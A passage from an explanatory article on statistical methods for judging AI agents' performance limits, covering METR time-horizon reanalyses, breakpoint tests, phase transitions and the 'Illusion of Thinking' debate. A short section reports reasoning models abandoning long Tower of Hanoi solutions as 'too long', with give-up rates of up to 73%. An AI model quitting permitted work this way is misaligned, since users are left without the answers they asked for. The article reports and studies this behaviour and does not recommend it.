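| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 1.2 hours |

That agreement is some reason to believe the standard fit was too high, but the correction is uncertain because it extends a loose trend into a region where there can be no data. In the simulations, doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. With LOESS, the curves for the noisy versions sometimes never crossed 50%, so the method produced no horizon estimate. METR concluded that noise might account for a 30% overestimate in the best models' 50% horizons, but couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

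ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, although someone working on a task and giving up is also evidence that it takes a long time. Counting the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

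The doubling time of the horizons was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change the ratios between them. But an error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time. For instance, if METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, the long tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

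### What equal ratios of horizon mean

The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. This could be false even if the times were measured perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested the assumption on METR's results for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

Their starting point was the logistic curve with a common slope, since it had already predicted best. It sets the logarithm of the odds of success to

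α − β log₂ *t*

where α is the model's ability. Their Model 1 replaces log₂ *t* with a function *f*(log₂ *t*), a monotone spline with four interior knots. All 26 models share the same *f*, which turns human time into difficulty for an AI. METR had tried splines before without much success, but it had fitted a separate one for each model. Sharing one spline lets the data from every model help determine its shape.

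Model 2 adds item response theory. Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, so each task gets its own:

difficulty = *f*(log₂ *t*) + family effect + task effect

All tasks in a family share the family effect, which replaces METR's 1/√*n* weights. Both effects are random with mean zero, and their typical size can vary with task length. To get a model's success rate at a given length, Nguyen and Fithian average over the difficulties that a new task of that length might have.

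Model 2 also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs. If runs were independent and the baseline curve gave the right probabilities, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would either all succeed or all fail. In the data, 83% did. Model 2 therefore draws a success probability for each pair of model and task from a Beta distribution around the predicted rate, much as Bowyer and colleagues do for grouped results. As a result, extra runs of the same task count for less.

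The fitted *f* is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for these models than tasks that take two minutes.

A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of human time adds 0.2 units of difficulty inside the flat stretch and 1 unit outside it. A tenfold jump is about 3.3 doublings, so going from 3 to 30 minutes takes 0.7 units of ability and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes 3.3. With a common slope like METR's, the smaller improvement raises the odds of success on any given task by about half, and the larger one raises them sevenfold.

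Horizons inside a flat stretch are also harder to estimate precisely. With the same invented figures, an error in a model's estimated ability that would shift its horizon by 20% elsewhere would shift it by a factor of 2.5 there.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves on data they had held back. They divided the 79 families into five groups, predicted the results in each group from the other four, and scored the predictions in four ways. One score is the log-likelihood described above, and another, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the prediction and the result. The other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, a failure on a task shorter than the horizon costs 0.8 points and a success on a longer task costs 0.2. The average cost is lowest when the horizon sits exactly where success falls to 80%. (They averaged each of these over nearby success rates,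 because a score at a single rate is noisy.)

Each score came in three versions that gave large families more or less weight, for 12 measures in all. Both new models had better point estimates than the baseline on all 12, and the baseline had outperformed METR's original method on 11.

Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis barely changes their horizons, which get the most attention. Most differences for individual models were too small to distinguish from chance, and the evidence for the flat stretch comes from pooling all 26 models.

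One of Nguyen and Fithian's results partly supports METR's chart. When they rescaled the abilities α from Model 2, these matched METR's horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than they matched Model 2's own horizons. An ability estimate draws on a model's results on every task, so a flat stretch in one part of the scale barely affects it. METR's numbers may therefore be good measures of ability but inaccurate, between 2 and 30 minutes, as estimates of how long a task the model can do.

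Human time predicts difficulty well for METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found only a weak relationship for other tasks. One, by METR, covered questions about videos, and the other, by a different group, covered a broad range of office work. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time before reporting any horizons. A straight band of points supports the usual reading of the horizon, while a shapeless cloud means the horizon has little meaning.

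### Near the hardest level tested

The two curves for Opus 4.6 differ by 2 points at four hours, 7 points at 12 hours and 12 points at 30 hours. Telling them apart at 30 hours with 80% power would take about 120 tasks of that length, each run once. METR's suite contained no task longer than 30 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 that January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

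If an agent still succeeds at a good share of the hardest tasks, the data show where its curve begins to fall, but the rest of the curve depends on the assumed shape. This is why the estimate for Opus 4.6 was so sensitive to the penalty, the easy failures and the choice of curve, while the estimates for weaker models hardly changed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. The lower end is less than half the estimate, and the upper end is more than five times the estimate and far longer than any task in the suite. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the estimate literally, partly because the human times for so many of the long tasks are guesses.

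Individual tasks also matter more in this region. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7.2. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had improved sharply over its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the result simply shows how much a few tasks can move an estimate. Estimates were already sensitive to a few tasks in 2025, when the best models' horizons lay between one and four hours. According to *How to game the METR plot* (2025), only 14 tasks in the suite fell in that range.

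In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Other suites have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests what OpenAI's model can do without first writing out its reasoning. Astra solved almost the whole suite, and the post places its 50% horizon only between 8 minutes and an hour.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the equivalent problem at the bottom of a scale, where a bad model and a terrible one both score zero. It combines many benchmarks of different difficulty in one statistical model, so that when one benchmark no longer distinguishes between AI models, another can. The resulting index lacks the main attraction of a horizon, a natural unit.

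METR itself responded by adding harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

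A working week is longer than the longest task in the old suite, so the old data could not have supported that figure. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If they are as rough as the earlier ones, a task labelled 40 hours could easily take from 10 to 160. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason for difficulty to keep rising linearly with the logarithm of human time beyond the range they studied. If difficulty levelled off among the week-long tasks, progress would look faster than it is, and if it rose more steeply, progress would look slower.

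Fitting a curve to the open-ended tasks is even harder. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Faisal notes that there are too few such tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them.

A horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam calculated 80% horizons for the companies' real work from internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

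## How to test for a threshold in complexity

Any curve that starts above 50% and ends below it has a crossing point, whether success collapses at one level or declines over many. A crossing point therefore isn't evidence of a sudden collapse, and the experimenter only has to estimate where it lies. Claiming a breakpoint or a cliff goes further because it rules out a range of smooth curves, so the experimenter needs a test that a smooth curve would rarely pass by chance.

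### An interval for a crossing point

Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function II*, deal with crossing points in experiments on human perception. These typically have 4 to 10 levels with 20 to 100 trials at each, and the standard error formulas are unreliable for so few data. Wichmann and Hill recommend a parametric bootstrap instead:

1. Fit a curve to the real results and record its crossing point.
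2. Use the fitted success rate at each level to simulate a new set of results with the same number of runs.
3. Fit the curve to the simulated results and record the new crossing point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the simulated crossing points is the interval.

In the last section's example, an exponential curve fitted to 120 runs put the 50% point at 22.5 steps, with an interval of roughly 17 to 30 steps.

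The simulated results come from the fitted curve, which may differ from the true one. Wichmann and Hill check how much this matters by repeating the simulation from eight nearby curves and keeping the widest of the nine intervals. Their method also treats all runs as independent, so a hierarchical bootstrap like METR's is safer if, for example, ten runs share each maze.

An experimenter who doesn't trust any fitted curve can report the two tested levels on either side of the threshold. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) does this for flaws of different sizes, where smaller flaws are harder to notice. On one family of problems, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected at least half the flaws at every tested size from 0.1% upwards, but fewer than half at 0.03%, so its threshold lies between those two sizes. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected every flaw, so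 the results show only that its threshold is below 0.01%.

### Searching for a breakpoint

Segmented regression fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. If *L* is the number of steps, a suitable model is

ln(success rate) = *a* + *bL* + *c* × max(0, *L* − ψ)

where ψ is the breakpoint and *c* is the change in slope there. For the example agent *c* is zero, because its curve is a straight line on this scale.

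If the experimenter fixes ψ before seeing the results, the ordinary p-value for *c* is valid. Usually, though, a program tries many values of ψ and keeps the one with the strongest evidence for a bend. This search raises the risk of a false alarm, just as testing every gap for a cliff does, and the ordinary p-value does not account for it.

Medical researchers have made the same mistake when dividing patients into high and low groups. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, warns that trying every dividing line and reporting the best p-value gives a false alarm about 40% of the time instead of 5%. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* gives an example, using the activity of one gene in brain tumours. In one group of patients, the best dividing line gave a p-value of 0.004 for a link with survival. Correcting for the search raised it to 0.094.

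Supremum tests correct for searching for the threshold's location by comparing the largest test statistic with the largest that chance would produce over the whole range searched. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives critical values for a change at an unknown date in a time series. For one parameter at the 5% level, the critical value is 3.79 if the date is fixed at the midpoint and 8.68 if the search covers the middle 70% of the data. If the date were fixed in advance, a statistic of 8.68 would have a p-value of about 0.003.

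The Davies test also works for pass-or-fail results. According to R Documentation's *Testing for a change in the slope*, it calculates the ordinary statistic at several places, ten by default, and corrects the smallest p-value. The correction uses the largest statistic, *M*, and the total variation, *V*, which is the sum of the changes in the statistic from each place to the next. For a bend in either direction,

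p-value ≤ 2 × ( Φ(−*M*) + *V* e^(−*M*²/2) / √(8π) )

where Φ(−*M*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −*M*. Suppose the statistic rises from 1 to 2.5 across the tested places and then falls back to 1. *M* is 2.5 and *V* is 3, so the p-value goes from 0.012 to at most 0.065. Astronomers use the same test in *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016) to check for a bend in the relation between the period and brightness of pulsating stars.

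These corrections are approximations for large samples. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tests a forecasting model of US economic growth for a break and gets a p-value of 0.008 from the supremum test, but 0.106 after simulating the test on data with no break. Andrews's table also assumes that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the data, which is false when the variable is complexity and the experimenter raises it. In a graded experiment, it is therefore better to simulate results from the fitted straight line many times, repeat the whole search each time, and count how often it finds a bend at least as strong as the one in the real data.

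A significant result shows only that one straight line fits badly, and the smooth curve may not be straight on the chosen scale. Logistic regression uses the log-odds of success. For the example agent, the log-odds fall by 0.15 per step between 5 and 10 steps but by only 0.03 per step between 80 and 160. With enough runs, a segmented logistic regression on the number of steps would find a highly significant bend in this agent's results, even though its error rate never changes.

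The estimated location of a breakpoint needs an interval too. Hansen finds a clear break in the variability of US growth in 1983, but the 90% interval covers three quarters of a year by one method and 13 years by another. If the interval reaches the edge of the tested range, there may be no threshold inside that range. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) looked for a level of interference at which a timing attack on a shared AI server stops working. Two segments explained 54% of the variation, compared with 1% for a single line, but the breakpoint's interval started at zero interference. Following a rule they had set in advance, the researchers rejected a threshold inside the range and concluded that the attack worked differently with any interference than with none.

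### How large a drop must be

For a cliff, the usual test of whether two success rates differ is too easy to pass. Every falling curve differs between two levels, and enough runs will always show it. The test should instead ask whether the drop exceeds a set size δ₀. The Miettinen–Nurminen score test does this with

*T* = (observed drop − δ₀) / √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs at the two levels. The rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are those that fit the data best while differing by exactly δ₀. If δ₀ is 30 points and each level has 100 independent runs, *T* passes the 1% significance level at 2.33. This takes an observed drop of 41 to 46 points, depending on how close the success rates are to 0 or 100%.

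The right value of δ₀ depends on how large a drop a smooth curve could produce between the same two levels. If the example agent succeeds at one level with probability *x* and the next level has twice as many steps, it succeeds there with probability *x*². The drop *x* − *x*² is largest when *x* is 0.5, and then it is 0.25. If the next level has *k* times as many steps, the largest possible drop is

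(*k* − 1) × *k*^(−*k*/(*k* − 1))

| Growth in steps | Success before | Success after | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 times | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 8 times | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 16 times | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

This limit is the same whatever the agent's reliability per step. If the number of steps doubles, an agent with a constant error rate per step can't show a 30-point drop, but it can once the number grows about 2.3-fold. The experimenter therefore needs to know how much the number of steps grew between the two levels before treating a large drop as evidence against a constant error rate. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, adding two disks looks like a small change but more than quadruples the number of moves.

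Error rates can also change within a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general formula for the chance of getting through *N* steps without failing:

*S* = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_*N*)

where λ_*t* is the chance of failing at step *t* after surviving until then. If λ is constant, this is the example agent's formula. But if λ starts near zero and grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the total risk. Success then falls from *x* to about *x*⁴, and a drop of 47 points needs no sudden change anywhere.

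*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found some evidence that error rates rise during long runs, with average accuracy per step falling from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. By contrast, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) found that error rates on single steps of the Tower of Hanoi stayed stable as the number of disks grew. That study ran the system on a random sample of steps, and the same method can help explain a sudden drop in performance. If steps are equally reliable on both sides of the drop, the extra steps may be enough to cause it. A sudden fall in step reliability would suggest that something new has gone wrong.

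### Change-point models and held-out levels

With many closely spaced levels, an experimenter may want to look for several cliffs at once. A change-point model divides the curve into stretches, each with its own success rate, and allows a jump at every boundary. Adding boundaries always improves the fit, so the program applies a penalty to each one. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses PELT, a common change-point algorithm, to look for changes in the language of a group of AI agents over a series of runs. The paper removes the overall linear trend before the search and requires at least three runs in each stretch. It then repeats the search with the penalty divided by √3 and again with it multiplied by √3. It treats the boundaries only as candidates and checks whether a separate measurement changes at the same time.

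Removing the trend matters because a model made of flat stretches can only describe a gradual decline as a series of jumps. Even after the trend is removed, a curved decline can leave enough of a pattern for the model to place a boundary where there is no jump. Before calling a boundary a cliff, an experimenter should check that the model with jumps predicts new results better than a smooth curve does.

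One such check is to leave out a level, fit both models to the rest, and see which gives the left-out results a higher probability. The last section's example had 20 runs at each of six levels from 5 to 160 steps. An exponential curve fitted without the 40-step level predicts a success rate of 0.29 there. A cliff model fitted to the same data has a rate of 0.70 up to 20 steps and 0.05 from 80 steps, and it has to use one of these for 40 steps. The agent succeeded in 6 of the 20 runs at that level. The exponential curve makes this result about 650 times as probable as the cliff model does, even when the cliff model uses 0.05, the rate that fits the result better.

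The experimenter should repeat this for each level and add up the log-probabilities. The check works best with several levels near the supposed cliff. If there is only one, omitting it leaves little data for fitting either model to where the drop occurs.

The smooth curve used for comparison also has to be plausible. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared 23,392 runs by ten models with what a constant error rate would predict. For most models, success fell faster than predicted from short to medium tasks. This doesn't establish a threshold, because a gradually rising error rate could produce the same drop. Average success was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium ones, 51% on long ones and 52% on very long ones, so the results on longer tasks don't show a collapse either.

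### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Several papers describe sharp drops in AI performance as phase transitions, like water freezing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, report that language models' accuracy on logic problems stays stable over some ranges of complexity and collapses in others. Their complexity score combines the number of logical operators with the number of reasoning steps, then transforms the result with an increasing function chosen partly to fit the data better. Such a function can compress a gradual decline into a narrow range of scores, so a steep curve is weak evidence of a threshold by itself. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) infers similar transitions from a few coarse levels of complexity. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) compares only two model sizes and acknowledges that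 it can't distinguish a sharp transition from a smooth change.

In physics, a phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In a finite one, the change happens over a range of conditions, and this range narrows as the system grows. Physicists therefore use a method called finite-size scaling, in which they measure systems of several sizes and check whether the change sharpens in a regular way.

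Random satisfiability is a computer science problem with a threshold. A program generates a formula of random clauses, using variables that can each be true or false. In 3-SAT, each clause lists a value for each of three variables, and it is met if at least one of them has its listed value. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values meets every clause. Formulas with few clauses per variable are almost always satisfiable, and those with many almost never are. According to Wilson's *On the critical exponents of random k-SAT*, the change happens at about 4.2 clauses per variable in 3-SAT and at exactly 1 in the simpler 2-SAT.

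For small *N*, the share of satisfiable formulas falls gradually around this ratio. For larger *N* it falls more steeply. *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* (2008) gives the scaling rule, which for large *N* amounts to

share satisfiable ≈ *F*( *N*^(1/ν) × (*r* − *r*_c) / *r*_c )

where *r* is the ratio *M*/*N*, *r*_c is its critical value, and *F* is a single falling curve for all sizes. The exponent ν determines how fast the transition sharpens, since its width shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/ν). To test the rule, a researcher plots the share of satisfiable formulas against the whole expression in brackets, using the same *r*_c and ν for every *N*. If the rule holds, the separate curves fall on top of one another.

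Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues found that this kind of scaling described their experiments with two to six variables per clause. *Critical behavior in the computational cost of satisfiability testing* extended it to the amount of computation a solver needs, and the median amount also took a common form across the transition.

Even a good match can mislead if the systems are small. Experiments on 3-SAT gave ν = 1.5 ± 0.1, but Wilson proved that ν must be at least 2 if it is well defined. Going from 100 variables to 10,000 narrows the transition about 22-fold if ν is 1.5, but only tenfold if ν is 2. The experimental error of 0.1 covered measurement noise but not the possibility that larger formulas behave differently.

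*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) applied the method to square grids of AI agents. Each agent saw its four neighbours' yes-or-no answers and chose its own. De Nobili varied the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks words, and measured how much the overall agreement fluctuated. In the Ising model, a standard physics model of magnets on a grid, the peak in these fluctuations grows with the grid's side length to the power 1.75. For the three language models tested, the powers were 1.02, 1.75 and 2.01.

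The middle result matches the theory perfectly, but De Nobili regards it as a coincidence. The agents that produced it, which ran on phi4-mini, hardly responded to their neighbours. They agreed at low temperatures because they all preferred the same answer, and this preference faded quickly as the temperature rose. Their largest grid was only 24 by 24. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) is similarly cautious about exponents from groups whose sizes varied only about threefold, and says a definite answer would require groups at least ten times larger.

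A performance curve for a single agent has no obvious counterpart to *N*, but an experimenter can still compare curves across larger environments or better agents and see whether the fall becomes narrower relative to its location. For the example agent, the fall never narrows, because success drops from 80% to 20% over a 7.2-fold increase in the number of steps, whatever the agent's step reliability. Training moves the curve towards longer tasks without changing its shape on a logarithmic axis. A fall from 80% to 20% that took a tenfold increase in complexity in small environments, a threefold increase in larger ones and a 1.2-fold increase in the largest would be much better evidence of a transition than one steep curve.

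### Song and Cai's world-model collapse

Song and Cai (2026) ask in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* whether AI agents suddenly lose track of their surroundings as they have more to remember. They call the result a phase transition only in the sense of a sharp change on their grid of tests, and don't claim finite-size scaling.

The study uses three simulated environments. In GraphNav, the agent finds its way through rooms whose doors depend on keys and switches. In ToolDAG, it calls software tools that need the results of earlier calls. In StatefulPuzzle, it moves objects between rooms, containers and slots to reach a series of goals. State size is roughly the number of things the agent must track, and state dependency is the number of conditions that link its actions to those things.

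The main grid combines state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6. Each of the 16 cells has 100 runs, from ten variants of each of ten basic designs, and each run lasts at most 40 steps. The agent uses Claude Haiku 4.5. At each step the model chooses an action from a written record of the environment and then updates the record. It also checks the action for errors, but the check can't change anything. The simulator tracks the true state, so Song and Cai can measure the record's accuracy at every step.

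In StatefulPuzzle, the agent succeeded every time at size 5 and never at sizes 20 and 40. At size 10, success fell as dependency rose. In GraphNav, size and dependency both contributed to the decline. In ToolDAG, the decline began earlier, and higher dependency lowered success even at size 5. The main drops in success were significantly larger than 30 points at the 1% level, after a correction for testing many pairs of cells.

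Song and Cai argue that gradually accumulating errors should produce a gradual decline, so they take the cliffs as evidence that the agent's memory has a limit. But the state size doubles between levels, and the paper doesn't report how many steps the shortest solution takes at each size. If the amount of work is proportional to state size, a constant error rate can't cause a drop of more than 25 points between levels, so the 30-point test rules out that explanation. But if the number of steps and the amount the agent must get right at each step both grow in proportion to state size, each doubling quadruples the work, and a constant error rate can cause a drop of up to 47 points.

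The StatefulPuzzle results allow a stricter check. A finer scan at the lowest dependency put Haiku's critical size at about 14. If this is where success crosses 50%, constant errors imply the following success rates:

| Work grows with | Size 5 | Size 10 | Size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State size | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| Its square | 92% | 70% | 24% |
| Its fifth power | 99.6% | 88% | 2% |

Only the last row comes close to both the perfect score at size 5 and the complete failure at size 20. A constant error rate is therefore a poor explanation unless the work grows extremely fast. The error rate could still rise smoothly with state size, because the comparison doesn't measure how step reliability changes between sizes.

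The 40-step limit could also be partly responsible. If some large puzzles take more than 40 actions to solve, every agent will fail them. The limit alone can't easily explain why different models collapsed at different sizes, although models that waste more moves would reach it sooner. Song and Cai found that the permitted length of a run had a significant effect. A program that solves each puzzle in as few moves as possible would show how many can be solved within the limit.

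The finer scan could test for a sudden drop in success better than the doubling grid. If work is proportional to state size, a constant error rate can lower success by at most 2.5 points between sizes 14 and 15. Even a 15-point drop there would be hard to reconcile with a constant error rate.

#### How the environments and runs were chosen

Song and Cai chose StatefulPuzzle for their confirmatory experiments partly because it had large drops. In a pilot with ten runs per level, they required success to change steadily with dependency, two models to show the same trend, and both models to have a drop of at least 20 points between neighbouring levels. Only StatefulPuzzle met all three. With ten runs per level, the difference between two levels has a standard error of up to 22 points, so chance alone could produce a 20-point drop.

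The main grid has its own runs, so a chance result in the pilot wouldn't by itself create a cliff there. But the pilot would have excluded an environment in which success declined gently, so the confirmatory experiments can show that cliffs occur, though not how common they are.

The score test also treats the 100 runs in a cell as independent, but they come from only ten basic designs, so they give less information than 100 independent runs would. If the correlation between variants of the same design were 0.6, each cell would give only as much information as about 16 independent runs, and a drop in the middle of the range would have to be about 70 points, instead of 46, to pass the test. A fall from complete success to complete failure would still pass easily, but a borderline cliff might not.

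#### Which fails first, the record or the action

Song and Cai also checked whether the record or the action failed first in runs near the cliff. They count the record as failed when its average accuracy over a few steps drops below one half, and the action as failed when the agent first attempts something impossible. Across the six combinations of environment and model, the record failed first in 71% to 78% of runs, both failed at the same step in 22% to 26%, and the action failed first in at most 3%. The record typically failed two steps before the action.

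This is good evidence that the agent acts on a mistaken picture of its environment, although the design makes errors in the record likely to come before impossible actions, because the agent chooses each action from the record. It is weaker evidence for a sudden limit, because errors accumulating gradually in the record would produce the same order of failures. With Haiku in StatefulPuzzle, the record's average accuracy was 84% three steps before the first impossible action, then fell to 68%, 51% and 39% over the next three steps.

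#### Critical sizes of four models

Song and Cai estimated the critical state size for four models at the lowest dependency:

| Model | Critical state size |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 9.8 |

According to the paper, stronger models reach the boundary later. But GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper alternative to GPT-4o, reached it later than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o-mini may happen to suit this agent's record-keeping format, or the difference of 3.4 in critical size may be partly noise. The paper gives no intervals for the critical sizes. A bootstrap that resamples the ten basic designs would show whether the order of the two models is reliable, and running both on the same puzzles would make the comparison more precise.

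## Whether a collapse lies in the agent or in the test

A sudden drop in performance can have several causes. The agent may be unable to handle harder instances, the instances may have no solution, the answer may exceed the allowed length, or a longer answer may give the agent more chances to make a mistake. In 2025, researchers argued over all of these explanations for a single set of puzzles.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

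In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They used four puzzles that a program can make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

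The main comparisons were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 against its non-thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model attempted each level 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

On the easiest levels, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking ones or better, and used fewer tokens. On middle levels the thinking models did better, and on the hardest levels both scored near zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved nearly every Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and almost none with eight, which takes 255. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

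Two other findings made the collapse look like more than a build-up of slips. The models thought more as complexity rose, then less as they approached the level where they collapsed, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. They also collapsed at about the same point when the prompt included an algorithm for the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning has a fundamental limit.

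The algorithm experiment is more convincing for the Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping. The Hanoi algorithm determines every move, so the model only has to carry it out. With the Checker Jumping algorithm, the model has to try each legal move and back out of dead ends, so it still has to search.

### Output limits and giving up

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, replied within days. Its first objection was that the answers were too long. In a replication on Twitter, models had stopped partway through their lists of moves with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

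Lawsen originally calculated that models could solve only six or seven disks within 64,000 tokens, assuming that they would rewrite the full list of moves at every step. Commenters pointed out that they don't. At about 10 tokens per move, the corrected limit is 12 or 13 disks. Most models collapsed before nine disks, so Lawsen now argues that they chose to stop, perhaps because they misjudged their own limits.

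In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models usually make a wrong move long before the end. With ten disks, the first error typically comes within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. The team also removed all levels above 12 disks. This is a good answer to the claim that the models ran out of space, since an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. It is a weaker answer to the claim that they gave up, because the team discarded answers that weren't in the requested format, and some of those may have been refusals.

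In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give up. They gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks. A panel of language models then sorted the failures into wrong answers and attempts the model had abandoned as too long or too complex.

| Model | Share of failures in which it gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% |
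| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

The two models at the top, which Shojaee and colleagues studied most closely, both refused nearly all of the hardest problems. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model on correct solutions that contained no such worries, which cut the rate of giving up by more than half. For these models, much of the collapse therefore came from behavior that training could change. That behavior doesn't clearly explain the fall in thinking tokens, though, because failed attempts that contained such worries used more tokens than those that didn't.

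Why models give up is less clear. Igbinedion and colleagues attribute it to poor estimates of length. Models that expressed the worry overestimated their token use by 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. But the models gave these estimates only after each attempt, so the figures don't show what a model expected when it decided to give up.

### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's second objection was that some River Crossing instances were impossible. At the higher levels the boat held three people, which is too few for more than five pairs to cross. Models received a score of zero on these instances.

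Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They note that most models already failed with three pairs, so the collapse remains even without the impossible levels.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran River Crossing with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable instances and ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats. It did worst with four or five pairs and three seats.

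With four seats in the boat, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating these two moves gets everyone across. A hundred pairs take 197 trips this way, so a long solution can still be easy to find. With three seats, there are far fewer safe ways to cross, and the solution has no such simple pattern. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of complexity unless the number of seats stays fixed.

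Lawsen found another mismatch in Blocks World. The prompt required a solution with the fewest possible moves, which is much harder to find than a merely correct one, but the simulator accepted any correct solution. A model that followed the instructions closely would have attempted a harder problem than it needed to solve to pass.

### All-or-nothing scoring and the half-life model

The third objection concerns scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.9999, an answer of 10,000 tokens is entirely right only 37% of the time. Lawsen doesn't think this is the whole story, because models can notice a problem and adapt. But the same calculation gives a useful baseline for the Tower of Hanoi. An agent that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would do this well:

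| Disks | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 127 | 255 | 1,023 | 4,095 |
| Success rate | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

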